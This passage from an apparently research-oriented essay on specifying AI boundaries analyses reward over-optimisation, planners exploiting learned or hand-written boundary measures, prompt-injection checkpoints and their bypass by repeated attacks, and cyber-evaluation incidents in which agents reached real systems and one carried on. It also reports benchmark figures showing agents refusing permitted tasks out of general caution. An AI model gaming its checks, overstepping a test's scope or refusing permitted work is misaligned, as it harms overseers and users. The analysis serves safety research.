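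They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. It is zero if the models are identical, and its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 8.2 nats for the best of 10,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-n selection was close to

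d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back where it started at d = α/β. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy has no warning. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Regressional effects with bell-curve errors also can't explain the fall in the gold score on their own, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy's score, only more slowly. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

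A more recent measurement shows how little extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. Their theory treats the true quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the average gain in true quality then satisfies

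gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the most favourable case, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. Beyond the point where K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot improve the limit, and it may make the results worse.

In the experiments, the best gain did grow roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The results for that proxy therefore do not show which of the first two curves is correct, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to the amount of data.

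These results are less reassuring than they look, because a search that is the right size for average quality can be far too large for a boundary. The gain is an average, so a rare violation hardly affects it. Developers of a boundary classifier also have no equivalent of the gold model, which Aouad and colleagues used to find the best size of search. With p = 1, their upper and lower limits imply that 300,000 comparisons can support a divergence of between about 7 and 13 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million answers. In the example at the start of this section, the best of 2,000 plans is a missed violation 18% of the time, and the best of 1.6 million almost always is.

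### When a penalty on change fails

Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimisation with a KL penalty, which reduces the system's reward as it moves away from its original behaviour. The penalty is meant to keep the system among cases that the learned measure handles well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence from the original behaviour, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

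Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such a penalty can fail completely. They divide the measured reward U into the true utility V and an error X:

U = V + X

The outcome depends on the tail of the error, which describes how quickly the probability of very large errors shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are an example, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

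If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Plans with rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. If a planner raises this to one in 100, average reward rises by about 20, and the divergence is 0.08 nats. If it instead raises the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000, average reward rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The policy behaves as before almost all the time, and the whole gain comes from very rare plans with enormous measured rewards.

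If those enormous rewards are errors and the true utility is light-tailed, the true utility is no higher than under the original policy. Kwa and colleagues prove this for systems like language models, where each action has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. A robot in a ward does not fit this description exactly, because the same command can have different results. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find one.

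Kwa and colleagues also have a favourable result. If the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The reward distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would reward unusually highly. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of divergence for a gain in reward of less than 0.03, so that text was not an example of the catastrophic case. They could not search all possible texts, of which there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

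Light-tailed error can still cause failure if it depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exactly right for plans more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the plans in between it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility. If a planner accepts only plans whose measured reward exceeds a high threshold, almost all of them come from the middle range, where true utility is at most 1. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the accepted plans levels off at 1, not at zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because plans near the top of the middle range pass most often. A boundary score that is accurate on familiar plans and erratic on unfamiliar ones could fail in the same way, with the planner choosing mostly unfamiliar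 plans because their scores vary more.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The catastrophe in Kwa and colleagues' theorem is weak in this sense, because utility only falls back to where it began. The strong version is the one that would hurt people, and Gao and colleagues' declining scores are closer to it.

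These results favour a yes-or-no predicate over a running score for how badly a plan intrudes. A predicate can only be wrong by a limited amount, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The reward for the task may still be unbounded. If an AI system trades shares, a single violation that the predicate misses, such as reading a rival's private messages, might earn more than all its permitted trades together. Capping the reward for profit would remove that incentive, but the system would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

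### A predictable invader

A hand-written boundary has no errors left over from training, but an optimiser can exploit a poor definition just as well. Critch's formula for infiltration, from *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, assigns zero to the coin that always lands heads, even though that coin completely controls the agent's interior. The following derivation shows that the coin doesn't have to be perfectly constant.

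Let the environment's bit E be 1 with probability 0.999, drawn afresh at each step and independent of the agent's present state. Let it overwrite the agent's interior every time. Anyone who knows E then knows the next interior exactly, so infiltration equals the uncertainty about E:

H(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits per step

In the earlier example, a fair coin overwrites the agent 10% of the time. Infiltration there is 0.052 bits, more than four times as much, yet the agent's interior still matches what it perceives 95% of the time. Under the predictable invader, perception has no effect on the agent.

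Infiltration measures how surprising an influence is, but what matters to the agent is how much control it has lost. The rule "the next interior is 1 with probability 0.999, whatever the agent perceives" describes the invaded agent very well. On Critch's account, it therefore counts as a good description of how the agent decides, and he says explicitly that a good description need not be a good decision. He also requires the agent's decisions to preserve its boundary, but this does not exclude the example, because the rule stays accurate as long as the invader behaves regularly.

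A planner that has to keep infiltration low would therefore learn to invade repetitively. It would control a man by giving him the same instruction every minute rather than varied ones. With enough repetition, it could bring the measured infiltration arbitrarily close to zero.

The proposed fix is to measure the effect of interventions instead of using observed statistics. An experimenter or a simulation sets E by a fair coin toss and records what happens to the interior. The next table compares the two measurements in bits per step.

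| What E does | Infiltration as observed | Infiltration when an experimenter sets E |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the interior with a fair coin | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrites it with a bit that is 1 in 99% of steps | 0.081 | 1 |
| Overwrites it with a bit that is 1 in 99.9% of steps | 0.011 | 1 |
| Overwrites it with a bit that is always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overwrites it 10% of the time with a fair coin | 0.052 | 0.052 |

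Under intervention, the four agents that have lost all control get the same score, and the one with a small leak scores far better. If the fair coin seems arbitrary, the experimenter could instead use whichever probabilities for E produce the highest infiltration, a maximum that information theory calls channel capacity. This leaves the first four results at one bit and changes the last only slightly, to 0.055 bits.

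The repair also helps with boundaries that look intact only because nothing has tested them. In a recording of a single bacterium drifting in still water, many ways of dividing up the scene will show almost no infiltration. Simulating heat, salt and predators would soon reveal which of these divisions separates anything.

But for a whole environment, somebody must choose which interventions to consider. A large enough fire can overwrite any person's interior, so the maximum influence over everything that could physically happen would always be high for everyone. One could instead measure how much a plan raises that maximum. Implanting a remote-controlled device in someone would raise it, as it should, but so would building a road, because cars could then reach people they couldn't reach before. A drafter would have to restrict the interventions to realistic ones, and the planner would look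 for an influence just outside the list. Nobody can carry out most of these interventions on people, so the measurement also depends on a causal model that is correct about situations nobody has observed.

### What a written specification leaves out

Even a specification that correctly measures each thing it includes may leave some things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person always wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

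They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in the objective, and get a higher score.

Suppose the residents of a care home value four things equally: protection from falls, correct medicine, undisturbed sleep and private letters. Staff time is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. At first the home provides 3 units each of protection and medicine and 5 units each of sleep and privacy, for a total of 16. Then a robot takes over with an objective that includes only protection and medicine. It uses the spare time to raise these to 5 units each, which lifts the total to 20. It then takes time from sleep and privacy until both are at zero and protection and medicine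 are at about 7.1 each. The robot's score has more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, but the residents' total is now also 14.1, so they are worse off than before the robot arrived.

In this example the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem proves that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. The theorem requires a condition on the person's preferences and the available resources, which is roughly that large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. It applies to any optimisation method that eventually achieves the best possible score.

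The theorem concerns an objective to be maximised, whereas a boundary is usually a constraint on plans, but much the same argument applies. If a specification requires only minimum levels of correct medication and protection from falls, a planner with some other task will meet those minimums and reduce sleep and privacy wherever that helps its task.

This is a good argument for a general definition over a list of particular prohibitions. A definition that protects everything inside a person's boundary also covers the attributes in there that no drafter thought of. This resembles one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, which is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the robot can do this, any gain on a correctly weighted objective is a real gain for the person. They expect it to be difficult because the set of unmentioned attributes is large and unknown. A boundary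 would protect the unmentioned attributes inside people, but not those outside, such as their food supply or the climate.

### Reducing the pressure

The simplest response is to search less. If the planner in the first example considers only ten plans, it chooses a missed violation about once in 1,000 times. But this gives up much of the benefit of a powerful planner, and small risks add up across many robots. If 1,000 robots each choose the best of 100 plans once a day, they will choose about ten missed violations every day.

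It is also hard to measure how much a planner has searched. Best-of-ten selection has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, but a limit of 1.4 nats would also allow a policy that chooses a missed violation up to 21% of the time, because the limit does not control which plans become more likely. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. Counting candidates works for a planner that generates and ranks them, but a planner that reasons its way directly to a good plan has no obvious candidates to count.

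Developers could also keep the boundary out of the planner's training and search, and consult the classifier only at the end. To see why this might help, suppose the planner in the same example looks at 100,000 plans without consulting the classifier and submits the best one. That plan is almost certainly a violation, but the classifier will catch it 99% of the time. The probability of a missed violation is therefore about 1%, compared with over 99.99% when the planner uses the classifier to filter plans during the search.

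The benefit disappears if the planner can try again after a rejection. About 1,000 violating plans rank above the best harmless one, and the probability that the classifier catches all of them before the planner reaches a harmless plan is about 0.004%. Developers would have to treat a rejection as a sign that something is wrong with the planner, and investigate before letting it submit another plan. If they instead train the planner to avoid rejections, the classifier becomes part of the training signal again. The calculation also assumes that the planner cannot predict the classifier's mistakes, which may not hold for a planner that sets out to attack the classifier.

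Finally, developers can retrain the classifier on the failures they find, or add the missing clause to a written specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which regular corrections work. They show that if the robot may behave as badly as its objective allows, the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. To get a better result, they assume that the robot never wastes resources, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain something it is scored on. The person must put the attributes that currently matter most into the objective, and the robot must change the world slowly enough for her to keep the objective up to date. Under these conditions, each step makes her better off until the attributes at the margin matter equally to her. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated corrections lead to the best possible state.

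But the person in this model can see the full state of the world and knows how much she values each part of it. She must also be able to change the objective without the robot interfering. A planner fast enough to be dangerous may not leave her time to react, and some violations are irreversible. Finding failures in simulation first would avoid some of this harm, if the simulation includes them.

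Retraining also changes which failures remain. Suppose half of the missed violations leave traces that people eventually notice, and the other half, like the secretly edited calendar, leave none. Even if retraining removes every violation that leaves traces, one plan in 20,000 is still a missed violation that leaves no trace. A search of 100,000 plans will choose one of these 99.3% of the time.

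## Attacks and unfamiliar conditions

A planner comes across errors in a boundary while looking for good ways to do its task, but an attacker searches for them deliberately, perhaps to make a care robot ignore a particular patient. A boundary can also start to fail without an attack, for example when a hospital moves the robot to a ward where most patients are sedated. Accuracy on ordinary test cases is a poor guide to either kind of failure.

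### Cases made to be misjudged

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often only slightly, to make a model's output wrong. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is above a cutoff. For one image of a patient, the total is 300 above the cutoff. If sensor noise moves each pixel up or down at random by 0.1, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 10 (0.1 × √10,000). An attacker can instead choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the total. Changing each pixel by the same 0.1 then lowers the total by 1,000, and the classifier fails to detect the patient.

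Engineers who tested this classifier on a million noisy copies of the image would find no errors, because random noise almost never moves the total by 300. Neural networks are more complicated, but they also combine thousands of inputs, so small changes can add up in them too.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test cases that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change of a permitted size. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because a failed attack does not show that every attack would fail. Suppose a classifier is right about 950 of 1,000 images. Known attacks change its answer on 250 of those, and a verifier can prove that no permitted change affects its answer on another 500. Its robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%, and a better attack could lower the upper figure.

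The proof is easy for the simple classifier. No change of less than 0.03 per pixel can move the total by 300, so an attacker who stays within this limit can't change the verdict on that image. The tools in the VNN-COMP competition prove similar statements about neural networks. But a blanket over the patient changes thousands of pixels by far more than 0.03, and nobody can write down every way an image can change and still show a patient. Engineers can also use adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered images with the correct labels. This protects best against the kinds of alteration they included.

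A written limit can do better than a learned one if its proof covers everything the attacker controls. The railing around the warehouse robot still protects workers if someone takes over the robot's software. To hurt anyone, the attacker would have to break one of the few assumptions the proof depends on, by moving the railing or lengthening the arm, and the engineers can guard those assumptions.

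AI agents that read documents and web pages face another kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint that inspects an agent's actions just before they take effect. It applies explicit rules, then traces where the data in an action came from, and finally checks the meaning of any action still unresolved. Suppose one agent copies payroll figures into a budget report and another tries to mail the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, but the checkpoint has a record that the figures came from payroll and can block the mail.

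On 1,220 cases from a public benchmark, the checkpoint stopped 96.59% of unsafe actions and intervened in 1.96% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with 12 misses among 352 unsafe actions and 17 false alarms among 868 safe ones. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Attempts on a real system would not be independent, and its operators could block the attacker after the first few. However, the attacker could also study the checkpoint and design attempts to get past it, whereas the benchmark's cases came from other researchers.

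### What past behaviour can rule out

Developers who have watched an AI system respect boundaries for a year would like to know whether it will do so in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much developers can infer from such a record under assumptions that favour prediction. It assumes that the system acts as if guided by a causal model of the world and always takes the decision that is best according to this model. It also assumes that the model is "grounded", meaning it gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the environment where the system was observed. The observers see the circumstances, decisions and outcomes, but not the model.

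Bellot and colleagues' example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. During the observation period, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. The system then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

For the other 60% of patients, nobody has seen how either treatment works at the new level. A's overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if it works for none of them, to 80%, if it works for all of them. The range for B is 40% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, the system might rate either treatment higher. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on everything observed so far. At the fixed blood pressure, B succeeds in 80% of cases and A in 20% under one model, while B succeeds in 40% and A in 80% under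 the other. Two systems with these models would behave identically until the second drug arrived, and then choose opposite treatments.

The observers can rule out A only if B's worst case is better than A's best. Let p be the share of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. If the treatments do not affect blood pressure and nothing else is known about the patient, A can be ruled out exactly when

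p · (b − a) > 1 − p

In the example, b − a is 0.5, so p would have to be more than two-thirds. Even if B always worked and A never did, p would have to be more than half. So the record can rule out a decision only if a condition that was already common becomes universal in the new environment. If a robot always asked for consent on a ward where 5% of patients were sedated, then by this test that record alone does not rule out any decision it might make on a ward where all patients are sedated.

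The problem is worse if the developers know that something will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour then cannot rule out any decision in any situation. Some knowledge of the new environment can help, but it is not always enough. In one version of the example, the system moves to an older population, in which 90% of patients have the relevant blood pressure instead of 40%. Even though the observers know this figure, they still cannot use the theorem to rule out either treatment.

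The favourable assumptions matter too. When they hold exactly, the system's expected advantage for B over A in the original example must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If the system's probabilities may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. It also widens if the system pursues a goal of its own that only usually agrees with the outcome people measure. If that goal is unrelated to the outcome, the observers learn nothing.

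Some of the system's beliefs are hard to infer even in the original environment, such as whether it thinks a decision harms a patient, meaning that she would have done better under the alternative. B works for 60% of all patients and A for 40%, so the system could believe that choosing B over A harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40% of patients. davidad's definition of piercing a boundary depends on a similar comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A developer therefore can't tell from good outcomes alone whether a system believes it is violating anyone's boundary.

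The theorems apply only to predictions from behaviour. Observing the system in several environments narrows the ranges, and so does knowing which variables can influence which. Bellot and colleagues think their results help justify work on designing and inferring world models, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends. If engineers can read a planner's world model, they can calculate what the planner will do on the new ward before sending it there. The model's predictions about sedated patients could still be wrong, but the engineers would at least know which predictions they were relying on.

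### When appearances and permission come apart

In a common kind of shift, how a task looks no longer indicates whether it is allowed. In ordinary data, requests that look dangerous usually are, so a learner can judge most cases correctly by appearance. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents still judge correctly when appearances are misleading. The paper uses "boundary" to mean the limit on what an agent may do, so it is relevant to agent boundaries by analogy.

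The researchers started from harmful tasks and used language models to write three relatives of each, with the same tools and a similar sequence of steps. For instance, an office agent might have access to an employee's medical file:

| Variant | How it looks | Allowed? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful source | Risky | No | Publish her medical file |
| Covert malicious | Routine | No | Share a project folder that turns out to contain the file |
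| Easy benign | Routine | Yes | Share the canteen menu |
| Hard benign | Risky | Yes | Send the file to a clinic, as she has authorised in writing |

The agent often has to start the task to find out what is permitted, as with the project folder. Language models simulated the tools and scored each complete run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety, with 2 as the pass mark. Human reviewers checked all 2,787 task families and found that the covert and hard variants differed as intended in 98.0% of them. People also scored agents' runs, and their scores were within one point of the models' scores in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for safety. Agreement within one point is a loose test on this scale, because one point can separate a pass from a fail.

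Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, and three agent programs built around them, on 1,000 families of four tasks each. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the share of hard benign tasks the agent completed minus the share of covert tasks in which it acted unsafely. An agent that ignored permission would score zero or less.

| Model or agent program | Hard benign tasks completed (%) | Covert tasks handled safely (%) | Difference (points) |
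|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 | 56.6 |
| Grok-4.5 | 52.0 | 95.7 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 45.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 | 39.5 |
| OpenClaw (GPT-5.5) | 36.6 | 99.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 | 34.5 |
| GLM-5 | 36.8 | 91.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 | 28.2 |
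| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 | 91.2 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0 | 82.2 | 27.2 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 28.1 | 98.9 | 27.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct | 53.8 | 71.6 | 25.4 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 38.5 | 83.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-FP8 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 10.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6 | 78.7 | −16.7 |

The agents respond to both the limit and how risky a task looks. Covert tasks look routine, so agents that went by appearances alone would carry out most of them, but the best agents avoid over 99% of the violations. The agents also fail at much permitted work that looks risky. Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety training largely makes agents more cautious in general. In 16 of the 17 configurations, agents that failed a matched pair most often handled the covert task correctly and the permitted one incorrectly.

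Results from the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B support this reading. The "uncensored" version completes 53 percentage points more of the permitted tasks and safely handles 31 points fewer of the covert ones. If the original version's caution had depended mainly on whether a task was permitted, removing it would have led to few additional permitted tasks being completed.

Some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill instead of caution. This is surely true of SmolLM3-3B, which did badly on almost everything. To help agents judge what is permitted, Yang and colleagues trained a small model that reads an agent's reasoning just before each action and corrects any misjudgments. With this correction and the same tools and instructions as before, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the hard benign tasks, which suggests it already had the skill to do more than half of them. Its safety on covert tasks stayed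 at 99.5%, but its safety across all four variants fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Across ten configurations, the correction raised completion of permitted work by an average of 18.2 points and safety on covert tasks by 5.4 points.

They also tried GuardAgent, which turns safety requests into a guard program and applies it to the agent's actions. With GuardAgent, GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.9% of covert tasks but completed only 18.2% of hard benign ones, 10 percentage points fewer than without it. Explicit code therefore doesn't by itself make an agent follow the true limit, because the code can test for something that often accompanies a violation instead of the violation itself.

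A boundary can wrongly block an action or wrongly allow one, and the two errors have very different consequences. If an office agent wrongly refuses to send the file, the employee can send it herself after a delay. If a surgical robot stops because an authorised incision looks like a stabbing, the patient may die. If its designers make it less cautious to avoid this, the result may be closer to the uncensored model, which acted unsafely in a third of the covert tasks.

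### When a written limit does not match the world

Written limits also fail under unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a report by OpenAI describe tests in which AI agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Some agents then acted against real organisations' systems, which they generally took to be part of the exercise.

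Irregular ran these test environments, and its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet access as unintentional. Other incidents that summer had different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in one incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. A mismatch of this kind therefore does not explain what those agents did.

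The sentence about internet access described the machines but did not forbid anything. Anthropic says that the prompt did not limit where the agent could look for its target, and that clearly stating which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept it off the internet. But the people who wrote the prompt had no reason to forbid something they believed was impossible. A proof that the warehouse arm cannot reach past the railing has the same weakness if nobody has checked that the railing is there.

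Every sentence in the prompt made sense, so finding the mistake required comparing the prompt with the machines. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody looked for the fault until Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a separate case. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

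The agents also had a learned sense of what they should not do, but it only partly made up for the missing limit. The oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. The second suspected that it had, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, but they show why a designer might want both written limits and learned judgement. An agent with learned judgement can sometimes notice that a written assumption is false.

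### Finding the fault and repairing it

The misconfigured tests partly support the view that a written limit fails at a known point, where people can repair it, while a learned one fails in places nobody can list. Once people had found the fault, they could state it in one sentence, and Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Irregular had resolved the issues and added safeguards. The 12 unsafe actions in 352 that a checkpoint misses can't be described that briefly unless they have something in common.

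ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) compares incidents at four developers, all disclosed within three weeks, in which models exceeded the limits of their cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown weakness in the barrier. Misconfigurations had given models from Anthropic and Meta access to the internet, and the list of permitted connections for Moonshot AI's model was too broad. Each fault could be located and repaired, but repairing one would not have fixed the others, and nobody had a complete list of them beforehand.

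Explicit rules make repairs easier to control. In Chen and colleagues' system, operators can install a new rule without changing the agents, and the checkpoint records which rule or stage led to each decision. If the checkpoint wrongly blocks a nurse's message, operators can look up the rule responsible and add an exception. To correct the same mistake in a learned classifier, they would add examples and retrain it, which might also change its decisions on unrelated messages. This advantage applies only to actions that go through the checkpoint. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover anything that bypasses it, and the unexpected internet connections offered a way to do so.

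The advantage also shrinks as a rule set grows. Consider two clauses from a hospital's rules on consent:

1. An unconscious patient counts as consenting to treatment that will save her life.
2. A refusal stands until the patient withdraws it.

Each clause is sensible alone, but the two lead to opposite verdicts on an unconscious woman who refused the treatment last week. Ten clauses have 45 pairs to check for such conflicts, and a thousand have 499,500. At a minute per pair, checking the thousand clauses would take about four years of full-time work. Conflicts can also involve three or more clauses at once.

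Repairs can create faults of their own, such as an exception for emergencies that overrides someone's refusal. If each repair has a chance r of introducing one new fault, removing a fault takes on average

1 / (1 − r)

repairs. This is 1.1 repairs if r is 10% and ten if r is 90%. The chance probably rises with the number of clauses, because a new exception has more of them to interact with. At some length, "repair it at a known point" stops being a fair description, even though every clause is still readable.

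A computer can do some of this checking. If the rules depend on only twenty yes-or-no facts, like the earlier rule about touch, a program can check all million or so combinations and list every one in which two clauses conflict or no clause applies. It can also show which verdicts change when somebody edits a clause. It can't find the combinations in which all the clauses agree on a wrong verdict, because that requires knowing the right one.

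The same program could record a learned model's answer to each of the million combinations, before and after retraining. People could then list what a learned boundary does as completely as what a written one does, although the list would not include reasons. Nobody could list the answers for every possible camera image, with either kind of boundary. Even a one-line written rule about people in an image needs a learned classifier to find them. How well people can inspect a boundary therefore depends on its inputs as well as on whether it was learned or written by hand. A short rule about signed forms is easy to check, provided that somebody also checks that the signatures are real.

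## Entities that neither the data nor the author foresaw

A sedated patient is a familiar entity in an unfamiliar condition, but a boundary specification may also have to deal with entities that did not exist when people wrote it or collected its data. Two simple rules show what can happen then. The skin rule places a person's boundary at her living skin. The control rule draws an agent's boundary around everything its decisions control, including whatever makes those decisions.

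The two rules give the same answer for nearly everything that happens to people today. Both forbid stabbing a woman or dragging her by the arm, and both allow greeting her or painting the house next door. They differ on the cases in the table below. An uploaded mind, which nobody has built, would be a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain.

| Case | Skin rule | Control rule |
|---|---|---|
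| A stranger sends commands to a woman's networked prosthetic arm | No crossing, because the arm has no living skin | A crossing, because her decisions normally move the arm |
| A technician edits an uploaded mind | No crossing | A crossing |
| Someone deletes one of two identical copies of that mind | No crossing | Depends on whether the copies are one agent or two |
| A rival takes over a company's bank account | No crossing | A crossing, if a company makes decisions of its own |

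The control rule's result for the prosthesis is more appealing, but the rule is harder to apply to cases lower in the table. The two copies always make the same decisions, so one could count them as a single agent, as the discovery algorithm did with identical solar panels. A company's decisions also govern what its employees do with their hands, which puts those hands inside both the company's boundary and the employee's. The rule doesn't determine which boundary takes precedence when an employee refuses an order.

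Uploads raise a further difficulty. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggests that another agent is sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about its internal state. If you could simulate someone's brain from a detailed scan, the idea of a boundary would no longer make sense. On this view, an upload would have a boundary against everyone except the company that stores its files, even though it most needs protection from that company.

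### What the data leaves open

Suppose a learner has 10,000 labelled scenes, and the two rules give the same verdict on every one. Whatever the labels are, they are equally probable under both rules, so Bayes' theorem gives

P( skin | data ) / P( control | data ) = P( skin ) / P( control )

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which one it learns. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does badly on untreated patients. Ordinary training tends to pick the most salient feature, so a boundary learned from photographs might depend on skin, which is visible, while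 one learned from records of commands and movements might depend on control.

A few ordinary cases do separate the rules. A paralysed leg has living skin, but its owner's decisions do not move it. If such cases make up one scene in 10,000, a random set of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. Even one example may not be enough. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the learner starts by favouring the skin rule by 1,000 to 1. One scene in which people object to a hijacked prosthesis shifts the odds towards the control rule by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05), so the learner still favours the skin rule by 53 to 1.

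*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this kind of situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce a system that remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. A care robot that had learned the skin rule would lose none of its skill, but it might use that skill to take over a patient's prosthesis and move her out of its way.

### Goodman's riddle

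In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction. In a common simplified version, something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t and blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. After t, emeralds would be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is.

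As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman accepts that nothing guarantees the future will be like the past. He asks why we treat only some of the statements that the data supports as legitimate conjectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) says that to learn by induction, we must distinguish the predicates that we may project onto new cases from those that we may not.

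A grue-like boundary rule is easy to write, such as "the boundary is the living skin for anyone born before 2030, and anyone born later has none". This rule fits every scene recorded so far, but nobody would adopt it. Goodman's explanation is entrenchment, meaning that people have projected "green" many times and have hardly ever projected "grue". Entrenchment can rule out the 2030 rule, but it does little to help us choose between skin and control, because people have long appealed to both when they object to interference.

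*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects Goodman's riddle with deep learning, offers another explanation, that green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. But our ancestors never had to deal with uploads, so this gives us no reason to trust our sense of what matters about one. Neural networks can also rely on features that people cannot understand, so a learner may settle on a rule that is neither of the two and has no name.

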